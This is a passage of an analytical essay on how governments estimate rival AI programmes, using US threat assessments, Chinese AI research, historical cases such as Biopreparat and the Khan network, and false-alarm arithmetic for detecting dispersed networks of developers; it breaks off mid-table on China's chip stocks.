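# How governments misjudge rival AI projects: intelligence estimates and decentralised networks of developers

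## What a government needs to know about a rival's AI work

Governments gather intelligence on foreign artificial intelligence (AI), much as they do on foreign missiles, to learn what a rival can do while there is still time to respond. A government that underestimates a rival may face a capability it has no defence against, while one that overestimates a rival may cut back safety work to outpace a rival that is not racing. Specialists call it an intelligence failure when a rival surprises or misleads a government because nobody collected the information, analysts misread it, it never reached the right person, or that person did not believe it.

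Most public argument about AI rivalry concerns a few large laboratories. A rival can also be a decentralised network of many developer groups that draw on one another's models, code, data and staff, with no group in command. There is no well-documented case of such a network reaching the frontier (the ability of the strongest AI models at a given date) undetected. The possibility deserves attention because a network of small groups has few of the large, fixed objects that intelligence agencies are good at finding.

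### From a question to a warning

Intelligence work starts with a question from someone in government. Collectors look for relevant material, and analysts use it to produce an estimate, which is a judgement, with stated confidence, about something the evidence does not settle. If the estimate points to danger, someone has to warn a person who can act on it, while there is still time, and explain what may happen and why it matters. Practice is messier than the cycle shown in textbooks, since analysts send collectors back for more material and collectors find things that nobody asked about.

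In the United States, intelligence priorities are set by the president and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) turns them into tasks for the country's intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, the CIA recruits human sources and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets satellite pictures. All of them also use open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software that means public material such as papers, job advertisements and company filings. Outsiders can use such material too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the contracting records of China's People's Liberation Army to work out the army's plans (CSET, 2026). Analysts at the CIA, the Pentagon and several departments write their own assessments, and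 the National Intelligence Council, which answers to the DNI, reconciles them into joint estimates that record dissent.

Governments have only recently made rival AI projects a higher priority. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects", a passage that researchers at the think tank IAPS highlighted in their comments on the plan. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the bodies that are to assess such projects as the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, and its inclusion reflects how much of the skill needed to judge a model is found outside those agencies.

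A year later Donald Trump's nominee for DNI argued that the agencies must focus more closely on AI and on China's economic challenge, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). Jay Clayton, the DNI as of October 2026, also chairs the administration's AI task force. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reports that the task force concentrates on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton therefore oversees the estimates and helps to steer the policy they inform, two roles that US practice usually tries to keep separate.

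Britain deliberately mixes the two. MI6 runs human sources and GCHQ intercepts communications, but the main joint judgements come from the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office, where senior officials from policy departments and the heads of the agencies agree a text together. The people who will use the judgement have already heard the argument for it, but their preferences can influence it. Neither design is much of a safeguard by itself. In 2002 both systems concluded that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found the stockpiles after the invasion.

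### Where it breaks down

The work can fail in collection, in analysis, in warning or in reception, and the remedies differ enough that it matters which.

In a collection failure, the agency never had the information. Suppose an agency flags only sites with at least 10,000 AI chips (processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100). Forty linked teams with 800 chips each would hold 32,000 chips between them without being flagged. In an analysis failure, the agency has the information but draws the wrong conclusion. An analyst may count a laboratory's chips correctly and still underrate its next model because she assumes that a given result takes as much calculation as it did last year.

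Warning fails when a sound judgement does not reach the people who need it. For example, analysts might establish that a foreign model can find flaws in power-station software, but classify the finding so highly that the engineers who run power stations cannot read it. Reception, the last stage, fails when an official reads the message but does not believe it. Someone who has spent two years defending chip export controls has a motive to doubt a report that the rival has caught up despite them. Real cases often combine several kinds of failure, and the surprise in January 2025 at DeepSeek, a single Chinese company, has elements of more than one.

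Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the best-known study of such a breakdown. Wohlstetter called a sign that points to a particular danger a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory signs around it noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables in 1941, and Wohlstetter thought Washington had plenty of signals. But officials were also receiving signs of a Japanese move against the Soviet Union or South-East Asia, and the relevant signs stood out only after the attack. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later objected that no decrypted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, which would make the case a failure to collect intelligence.

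Their disagreement carries over to AI. If Wohlstetter's diagnosis fits, more data on foreign laboratories will help little and may hurt, since any start-up can easily add to the noise by announcing that it has beaten the best American model. If Kahn's fits, the agencies need sources they do not have. Wohlstetter looks closer to the truth for published models, which attract many claims, and Kahn for models that a laboratory keeps to itself. Analysts deal with noise by using indicators, which are observable signs they choose in advance because each would make one account of the rival more likely than another. A run of job advertisements for engineers who can link distant data centres might be one. Choosing indicators beforehand stops analysts from deciding afterwards that all the evidence pointed the same way.

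### How a frontier model comes about

To choose good indicators, an analyst has to know what goes into a model. A language model is stored as a file of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values, have the model predict each next token (roughly a short word or part of one) in a text, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

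The calculation involved, known as compute, comes in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than the largest runs now use. If an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, 10,000 of them would finish in about 17 days and 800 in about seven months.

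A government needs to know about a rival's methods and people as well as its chips and data. Methods determine how much ability a developer gets from each FLOP, and they spread between laboratories. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Kyle Chan described a DeepSeek design called sparse attention, which reduces the compute a model needs to relate each token to the others. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, has adopted the approach, and Moonshot AI has a different design that handles up to a million tokens at once with much less compute and memory. People matter because much of what they know, including which attempts failed, never appears in papers.

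The long first training run, usually called pre-training, produces a model that continues text well but does little else reliably. Developers then refine the model by training it further on selected examples, on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers, where training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. They may also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of another developer's model to acquire part of its ability. When the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed as it answers requests, but many models do better on hard problems when they can use more compute for each answer.

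The three stages look different to an outside observer. Large-scale pre-training is a long, heavy load, typically on tightly connected chips. Refinement can consist of many separate attempts at problems, which can run on machines in different places. Running the model for users looks like any other cloud service.

### Secrets, and results that nobody has yet

Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, distinguished between secrets and mysteries. A secret is something that someone knows and hides, so a spy or satellite can in principle obtain it, while a mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet.

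The number of restricted chips in China is a secret. In November 2026 Clayton told CNN that, on the facts alleged in an indictment, China appeared to have had access to advanced American chips despite export controls. He did not specify models, quantities, recipients or channels, according to Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says*. Buyers and middlemen each know some of these details, and the agencies may too.

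Even the rival's own developers cannot know exactly what their next training run will produce. They can forecast fairly well how far a model's average error in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but they are much worse at forecasting which tasks the model will then manage, and a run can go wrong. A spy in the laboratory director's office could report only what the director hopes will happen. A government that mistakes this uncertainty for a secret will keep asking its intelligence collectors for information that does not exist, and will blame them when the estimate turns out wrong. An honest estimate can offer a range of outcomes with probabilities.

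### Why a missile is easier to watch

Intelligence agencies publish numbers for missiles, though missile programmes also have secrets and uncertain futures. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a public report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, puts the number of missiles that currently threaten the US homeland at more than 3,000 and projects more than 16,000 by 2035. A missile programme has test flights, launchers and plants with few civilian uses.

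AI offers much less of this. Civilian and military AI run in buildings that look alike, down to the cooling and power lines. DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's effort to modernise military healthcare, according to a think tank analysis cited by the security news site The Cipher Brief (2026). Satellite images would not show that use. Once someone has a model's parameters, making another copy takes almost no effort, so counting models is much less informative than counting warheads. Developers can also make models more capable without a new building, through better refinement or a cheaper design of the kind that Chan described. ODNI acknowledges a version of the problem, though in its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, where it says that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to detect a programme or follow its progress.

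Some AI work is easier to assess than a missile. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters its developer has published) and test it the same afternoon, but nobody can do that with a rival's missile. Chips are physical goods, and few regions make the advanced ones, which should help governments track them. The hardest work to assess is whatever a developer does not publish and can do without a large new site.

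### Four questions for an estimate

A useful estimate has to cover what the rival can do now, what it has built but not released, how fast it is progressing and what it intends to do. Evidence about any one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

A rival's present ability is the easiest thing to estimate, at least for published models. The Cipher Brief reports assessments that open Chinese models trail the best proprietary American ones by three to six months, and a broader estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of closer to seven. The size of the lag depends on the measure used. A state's ability also depends on more than its models' scores. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the same outlet that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, with better operational data and links to command systems.

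There is little public evidence about unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have "limited visibility" into China's non-public models, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than comparisons suggest. This is one practitioner's opinion, but his reasoning is sound. A laboratory's best internal model is presumably at least as good as its best published one, so published models indicate the minimum a rival can do. They don't indicate a minimum for the gap between China and the United States, because American laboratories also hold back models.

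A government needs more than one way to gauge a rival's speed. Suppose ability on some measure doubles every six months on both sides and the rival is six months behind. The rival then has half the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to three months on both sides and the rival is still six months behind, it has a quarter. The gap in ability can therefore widen while the lag stays constant, and a shorter lag does not necessarily mean that the rival has closed the gap.

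A rival's intent is partly secret and partly undecided. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers four interpretations of China's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks) and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. According to the paper, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. If that is right, even Beijing's secret documents would not settle what China intends. An analyst who assumes that the rival shares her own side's goal will mistake ordinary commercial work for a race to build AGI.

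### What the 2026 assessment covers

The Annual Threat Assessment is the fullest regular public account of how the US agencies answer such questions. In the March 2026 edition, ODNI describes AI as a defining technology of the century, says it has helped choose targets in recent conflicts, and explains why advanced chips matter. ODNI ranks China as "the most capable competitor" and says it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It credits China with a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, repeated the ranking to senators on 18 March and added that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and would probably accelerate cyber threats (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

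According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), this edition gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, but contains almost nothing on disinformation and election interference, which drew much comment at the 2024 hearing. The outlet mentioned the omission alongside the administration's dismantling of programmes against misinformation. If the two are connected, the gap arose when the government chose its questions, before any collector or analyst started work.

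The AI pages contain little on the four questions. They rank China without giving the size of the gap, and they don't mention unreleased models. They describe speed only as "robust progress" by "other global powers", with no rate, chip count or named laboratory. They are most definite about intent, though the wording has changed between editions. The 2025 edition, as quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, said China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030; in US usage the phrase means a probability of about 95 percent or more. The 2026 edition states the aim without qualification, and its AI section never uses "probably" or "likely". Elsewhere ODNI uses both hedges and figures more freely. It says that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and that Russia's Arctic fleet has 42 icebreakers, eight of them nuclear.

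The agencies may still have the numbers, since the document is unclassified and covers mainly the year ahead, and the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more in a classified setting. In August, CNAS still recommended that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Secrecy also makes the agencies' record harder to check. Readers will be able to check the missile projection in 2035, but the AI pages contain no forecast of China's technical progress precise enough to score.

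## Choosing whom to watch, and why dispersed programmes are missed

Before an agency can count a rival's chips or test its models, it has to choose specific targets, because it can't collect intelligence on "Chinese AI" in general. A satellite operator needs coordinates, an interception team needs a phone number or an email address, and an officer who recruits human sources needs the name of someone who might talk. A group that isn't on the target list can go unobserved even if the agency has the equipment to observe it.

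### From a priority to a list of names

American officials rank their intelligence priorities in a grid called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which pairs topics with countries and non-state groups. The grid includes terrorist organisations, so it could also include a network of AI developers, but only after someone recognises the network as an actor worth tracking.

Analysts then split a priority into narrower questions, such as who in the country has trained a strong model and which institutes the army pays. To answer them, they usually start a list from what the agency already knows, such as a published model, a contract or a remark by a source, and then follow connections to add to it. This works well for large organisations, which have many contacts, but a university group with no army contract and no famous model is several connections away from anything on the list.

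RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) gives an idea of what a first draft of a watch list might contain. The report, from an American research organisation, sorts Chinese AI organisations by what they supply. Under foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build), it lists the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, the model families of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and the publicly funded Beijing Academy of AI. Its research entries include Shanghai AI Lab, Zhejiang Lab and two universities. RAND offers these only as examples, but still revised the table a day after publication on the advice of specialists. Names also change, and Chan's testimony refers to Zhipu as Z.ai.

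Watching known AI organisations is a different job from finding unknown ones, and Scher (2026) treats the two separately in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The paper is about checking compliance with a ban on some AI research, but an intelligence agency has the same detection problem without a treaty. It can watch a known laboratory by intercepting messages, following payments for chips and talking to people close to the staff. To find an unknown one, it first has to identify who would be likely to do such research. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes were, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

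### Why lists favour one large project

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that China has many competing AI companies, which Washington often mistakes for a "state-directed monolith". In its examples, ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed and competes for Chinese consumers, MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud service. The article compares Washington's strategy of maximum acceleration and denying China chips to the race for the atomic bomb and the Cold War contest in space.

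An official who has those races in mind may well expect the rival to have one big project. Routine intelligence work also encourages that expectation, because a large state project is easier to list and explain. It has a director, a budget and a site, which are the details that go on a target list, and a briefer can describe it in one sentence. To describe forty small groups, the briefer needs a chart, and an official who sees it will reasonably ask why any of them matters.

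The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage to justify studying unlikely futures. The planners' tendency is understandable, because most unfamiliar possibilities are also improbable, and an agency that tracked them all would have too few analysts left to watch known developers such as DeepSeek. A list of big laboratories takes little work to maintain, and it covers the organisations that have produced the strongest models so far.

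A watch list does not work smoothly even for named organisations. In a study of AI development in Wuhan, CSET concluded from DeepSeek's sudden emergence that Washington and its partners have no dependable way of following Chinese advances in AI. A group without a name would presumably be harder to track than DeepSeek, which has a name, an address and published papers.

### The constructed example

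Suppose that, of the forty linked teams in the constructed example mentioned earlier, twenty work in firms, fourteen in universities and six in volunteer groups. Each team can use 800 AI chips. The firms lease theirs, the universities use public computing centres, and the volunteers depend on donated time at cloud companies. All forty build on the same open-weight model. A team that improves the model usually publishes the new version or at least describes the method, and other teams adopt it. Engineers change teams every year or two and bring what they know with them, including which experiments failed. Nobody directs the network, and some of the teams have never dealt with each other.

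A foreign agency monitoring the country opens a review only when a site has at least 10,000 AI chips. The teams have 32,000 chips in total, but no single site reaches the threshold, so the agency opens no reviews. The teams are also absent from its list of named targets, which contains only large laboratories, because none of them belongs to one.

For training a single large model, 32,000 chips in forty places are less useful than the same number in one place, but they are much better suited to trying out ideas. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the innovations in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had arrived at about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. At eight chips per experiment, a team with 800 chips could run a hundred experiments at once, and the forty teams could run 4,000. Scher knows of no method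 that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

However, many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large models, and developers find out which only by running larger tests. The benefit of some of the most important innovations also changes with scale. So the teams in the constructed example could look for ideas unobserved, but to confirm the best ones they would probably have to do something more conspicuous, such as pool their chips or rent a big cluster for a month. They might instead publish and let a large laboratory run the test. The agency would then see the result at a laboratory it already watches and might never learn where the idea came from.

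The constructed example is unfair to the agency, because no competent agency relies on a single rule, but it isolates one problem. A rule applied to each site separately cannot detect a programme that exists only as the total of many sites.

### Four arrangements behind forty small clusters

An analyst who came across all forty teams would still not know what she had found, because several different arrangements could explain forty modest clusters running similar software.

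The teams might be an open-weight community, in which people download a published model, modify it and often publish the result. Such communities can be enormous, and The Cipher Brief's article puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen at more than 180,000. Sites that host models often record which earlier model a new one comes from, and much of the discussion takes place in papers and open forums, so an outsider can see almost everything except the versions that a team keeps for itself. No one has written a master plan that an agency could steal. An agency can still miss the overall progress, because each contribution is minor and no one is responsible for adding them up.

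A state that secretly directs a network of contractors has a plan to hide. A ministry could give each team part of the work, tell it only what it needs to know and let it continue its normal business as cover. The teams' published models and papers might look just like those of an open community, so an outsider would have to look for differences in funding and administration, such as grants with a common origin, staff who suddenly need security clearances, or a promising series of papers that stops without explanation. A single well-placed source in the ministry could reveal the whole arrangement, whereas a source in an open community could describe only her own part of the community's work.

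Distributed training means that chips at several sites train one model together. The term doesn't indicate who is in charge, since one company can split a run between its own data centres and strangers can share one over the internet. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, coordinated a run on three continents and announced the project itself. The model had 10 billion parameters, which was small for the time. Participants have to run compatible software for weeks and exchange updates on a schedule, so an agency with access to their network traffic could look for a regular pattern. But in satellite pictures the sites would look like any other small data centres.

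The forty teams might also be building systems from other developers' models instead of training any themselves. Software can send a programming problem to one model and a proof to another, then have a third check the answers. Such a system can do better than any of the models in it, though the gain varies considerably between tasks. The teams need chips only to run the models, and need none if they use the developers' paid online services. In that case, the best evidence is in the account records of the companies that sell those services, and some of those companies may be in the watching agency's own country.

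These arrangements can overlap, since a ministry could secretly pay some members of an open community, and teams that began by sharing models could later train one together. In the constructed example, the teams are an open-weight community with no ministry behind them, but the agency cannot know this at the start. If it assumes a hidden programme, it will attribute a common purpose to the teams and spend years looking for orders that don't exist. It may overlook the one team in forty that has a secret customer if it assumes they are all hobbyists.

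### What RAND means by centralisation

Pavel and colleagues, writing for RAND, sort possible futures with AGI along two axes. The first is centralisation, which ranges from a single actor or small coalition developing AGI to many actors being able to develop it. The second is the geopolitical outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. Combining the two gives eight scenarios, which they tested in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences and do not present them as likely.

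Their account of what makes AI development more or less centralised is the most useful part for someone drawing up a target list. High costs and strict controls on chips favour a few large actors. A technical breakthrough that makes training much cheaper would let many more take part. Sharing can centralise development if states pool resources in a formal coalition, or decentralise it if researchers collaborate in the open. Developers also influence the outcome, since any of them can spread a model by publishing it. An agency could treat changes in these conditions as a sign that its list has become too short, even before it knows which names to add.

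The RAND axis does not fully fit the constructed example. Pavel and colleagues' summary table defines decentralised development as multiple actors in a tight race to develop AGI, and in their first scenario companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan each build robust AGI systems. Ten giant laboratories in ten countries would therefore count as decentralised, and an agency could watch all of them with an ordinary list. In the constructed example, no single team could build a frontier model, though the teams might be able to build one together. The axis captures how many organisations could reach the frontier alone but not how many would have to combine to get there, and an agency needs to know both.

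### Conflicting readings of China

People who have studied China's AI effort closely disagree about how centralised it is. CNAS examined the evidence through four lenses and found that the truth mixes all four, which makes it harder to draw up a list of targets. It also warns that AGI might emerge gradually, without an observable moment, in which case an agency waiting for a decisive event at a known site would never see one. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia* (2026) reports that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS paper, does not think China is pursuing AGI as a formally defined national goal, though some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term prospect and the current five-year plan refers to exploring paths towards it.

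Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes much more direction from the state. In Johnson's account, a Politburo session under Xi Jinping in 2018 made frontier breakthroughs a way to increase national power, Beijing and several provinces set up AGI initiatives from 2020, and the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 added AGI-linked targets to the benchmarks for national modernisation. CSET's Wuhan study also attributes the goal of AGI to both the national government and DeepSeek.

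Others read the same record differently. The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, reports no signs of major investment in a Manhattan Project-style AGI project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's policy focus have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer in a Chinese race to AGI and a sceptic. The believer points out that DeepSeek's chief executive met both the premier and Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough. The sceptic answers that the two leaders meet plenty of technology companies every year and that the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD.

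Much of this dispute is about what counts as pursuing AGI. Johnson's evidence gives good reason to think that officials have adopted the goal in their plans, but writing a plan costs far less than buying chips and hiring staff, and a series of provincial initiatives suggests many centres of activity rather than one. The lack of visible investment in a giant project is somewhat better evidence that no such project exists, but it is far from conclusive, because a government that wanted to hide one would also hide the money.

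The readings would produce very different lists. An analyst persuaded by Johnson would start with ministries and state laboratories, while one persuaded by Brookings would follow companies and their customers. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* would add makers of robots and drones, because it documents state support for putting AI into machines that act in the physical world, partly as a path to AGI. The RAND industrial study would add computing centres, because it describes vouchers that subsidise computing and a national network meant to pool computing from public and private data centres. If these schemes work as intended, a small Chinese team may be able to use far more computing than it owns, and an agency that counted only the chips on the team's premises would underestimate it. RAND also finds that China allocates chips inefficiently, so a team may get less computing than it is entitled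 to.

### Biopreparat: a weapons programme behind a civilian front

Past weapons programmes offer some evidence of how governments miss dispersed work. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded its own programme. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and industrial biology, whose institutes worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox for military use. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that it had about 30,000 staff.

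Western agencies had evidence of Soviet biological weapons, but they missed how much of the work had moved into civilian institutes. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a closed military laboratory, and in 1980 the US government said publicly that it suspected an accident there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Because the laboratory belonged to the army, even a correct reading of the outbreak led analysts to the military part of the programme.

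Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided the evidence that settled the matter. He defected to Britain in October 1989, fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, and described the organisation from the inside. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year.

Biopreparat is a good precedent for contractors under hidden direction but a poor one for an open community of developers. It had a headquarters and a chain of command, which is why one defecting institute director could explain so much. The Biological Weapons Convention also made much of its work incriminating in itself. A Chinese engineer who defected and described a large programme to improve language models would be describing what dozens of companies advertise. Secrecy is probably also harder for AI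 developers, because they need customers and like to publish, while a plague laboratory can operate without customers or publications.

### Iraq before 1991: a method that nobody was looking for

When the US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list contained two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), a study that the US Air Force commissioned. The list left out nearly all of the programme, even though Iraq was one of the most closely watched countries in the world.

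Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets. A magnet bends the paths of charged uranium atoms, and atoms of the lighter isotope, the one needed for a bomb, bend slightly more than the others, so they can be collected separately. American scientists used this method in the Manhattan Project, but the United States dropped it for large-scale enrichment soon after the war because it used so much electricity. Analysts in the 1980s mainly watched for centrifuges, the more modern method, and for the specialised imports that centrifuges need. International inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha and checked the material that Iraq had declared. The largest separation plant was elsewhere, at Tarmiya. David Kay, a leader of the later inspections, reported that its power arrived through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away.

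After the war, an Iraqi engineer defected and revealed the programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the magnet equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the work in July. The programme had produced too little enriched uranium for a bomb, and the uranium was too weakly enriched. The surprise made analysts readier to assume the worst about Iraq in 2002.

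Although the work was spread over many sites, one government ran it, so the case is of little use for understanding networks as such. It is more relevant to the choice of indicators. Analysts had a list of methods as well as a list of places, and they had left out a method that every specialist knew. An agency that equates progress in AI with ever larger training runs could similarly miss a cheaper way of training or a system assembled from existing models. The AI analyst's task is harder, because a careful person in 1985 could have listed all the physically possible ways to separate uranium isotopes, while nobody can write such a list for AI. Inspectors also learned the full story only because Iraq had lost a war and had to admit them.

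### The Khan network: dispersed, and penetrated

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home in 1975. He ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and from the late 1980s supplied centrifuge technology first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. His suppliers and middlemen worked in Dubai, Malaysia, Switzerland, South Africa and several other countries. Many of the workshops made parts that also had innocent uses, and some of their makers may not have known what the parts were for.

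A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network was dispersed, but British and American intelligence still detected it. The Butler review of British intelligence (2004) records that by 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee was following the network's supply of enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, thought to be Libya. George Tenet, the CIA director, said in February 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

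The agencies did well, but they were late, since Iran had bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's associates in 1987, well over a decade before the network was broken up. Part of the delay was deliberate. An agency that has infiltrated a network learns more by waiting, but the network keeps making deliveries in the meantime. A government facing fast progress in AI might not be able to wait that long.

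Khan's network also had weaknesses that the forty teams in the constructed example lack. He and a few associates in Dubai handled the important deals, so agencies could find the rest of the network by following them. The customers were few, the trade was illegal in many of the countries concerned, and the goods had to cross borders in crates. The network's electronic designs for nuclear weapons were the part most like AI, and the agencies never fully recovered them. Investigators found designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, but nobody could be sure how many copies existed.

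Every programme in these cases had a centre. Governments have sometimes missed dispersed work under central direction for years, and have sometimes penetrated it. The historical record has no direct precedent for a leaderless network, so any claim that one would be undetectable, or easy to detect, is an extrapolation.

### Watching functions and links, and the price in false alarms

The most obvious remedy in the constructed example is to lower the alarm threshold from 10,000 chips to 500. Suppose the country has 1,000 clusters between those two sizes. Forty belong to teams in the network, and the other 960 belong to banks, hospitals, car makers and universities doing ordinary work. The new threshold flags all of them, so 4 percent of these alarms are right. If each review takes an analyst two days, nine analysts will need about a year to finish. A rival that learns the new threshold can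 also stay below it, just as it could stay below the old one by building a site with 9,000 chips.

The agency could also watch functions, looking for signs of the activities that any group would need to carry out to improve advanced models. It might look for firms that hire people to link distant clusters, or for a university group that suddenly rents a large cluster for a few weeks. Suppose such a sign turns up in 80 percent of the forty teams and in 5 percent of the other clusters. The agency then has 32 correct alarms and 48 false ones, and misses eight teams. This is far better than reviewing everything, but 60 percent of the leads are still wrong, even though the sign is sixteen times as common inside the network as outside it.

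Requiring a second, equally good sign would only partly solve the problem, because the two signs would be related in practice. An ambitious but ordinary AI company hires unusual engineers and also rents big clusters. If the signs were unrelated, about 26 of the teams and only two or three of the other clusters would show both. But if half of the 48 false alarms show the second sign too, the agency is left with about 26 correct alarms and 24 false ones, and it now misses fourteen teams. All these rates are invented, but the general difficulty doesn't depend on them. Members of the network are rare among similar organisations, so even good signs will pick out many of the wrong ones.

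The agency could instead start from one team and trace who used to work there, whose code it uses and who pays it. Investigators uncovered much of the Khan network this way, and the method suits groups that can't be detected by watching any single site. The effort required depends on how rare the links are. More than 180,000 models descend from Qwen, so a shared base model is almost no evidence that two groups work together. Shared methods are not much better evidence, because rivals also copy each other, as Z.ai did when it adopted a DeepSeek design. An engineer who moves between two obscure teams, or unpublished code that turns up in both, is stronger evidence.

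Treating links between people as grounds for suspicion can harm those people as well as waste analysts' time. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018 to counter economic espionage, came to include prosecutions of academics over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Several of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin. Prosecutors need stronger evidence than intelligence analysts do and their mistakes do more direct harm, but both make the same error when they read too much into a link. People in this field routinely move, publish together and share code, so a link between them is weak evidence of a common purpose.

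False alarms can also distort what policymakers believe. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans overrate Chinese AI partly because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole field. Qian is writing about public debate, but a classified list could easily encourage the same mistakes. A briefing slide can present eighty flagged clusters as "eighty suspected AI sites", although on the figures above 48 of them have nothing to do with the network. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes argues in the CNAS paper that chips, energy, software and skilled staff are civilian or dual-use goods, and that their presence doesn't automatically prove that a secret programme exists.

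An agency can combine these methods. It could keep its list of large laboratories, since the strongest known models come from them, and assign a small team to groups that are not on the list. That team would start from functions and follow links only from leads that had survived a review, with a written rule for when to drop a lead. In most years it would find nothing important. Its managers would have to defend its budget every round against colleagues who can show what they learned about DeepSeek, and those colleagues will have been right to object to the spending if the network never appears.

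## Counting chips, buildings and power

An agency that has chosen whom to watch can start with hardware, which is easier to measure than skill or ideas. It can count the chips that have reached the rival country or look for the buildings that house them. It needs both methods, because a national total does not show who controls the chips and a search for buildings misses small buildings.

Chips differ so much in performance that a plain count means little. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, but this ignores memory speed. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within US export rules, equal to only 224,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives both numbers and describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at running finished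 models for users, because its memory is very fast. The H20s therefore add modestly to China's capacity to train models and a good deal more to its capacity to run them.

### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk adds up four channels and arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
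| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Accounts of Nvidia and AMD |
| Chips made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
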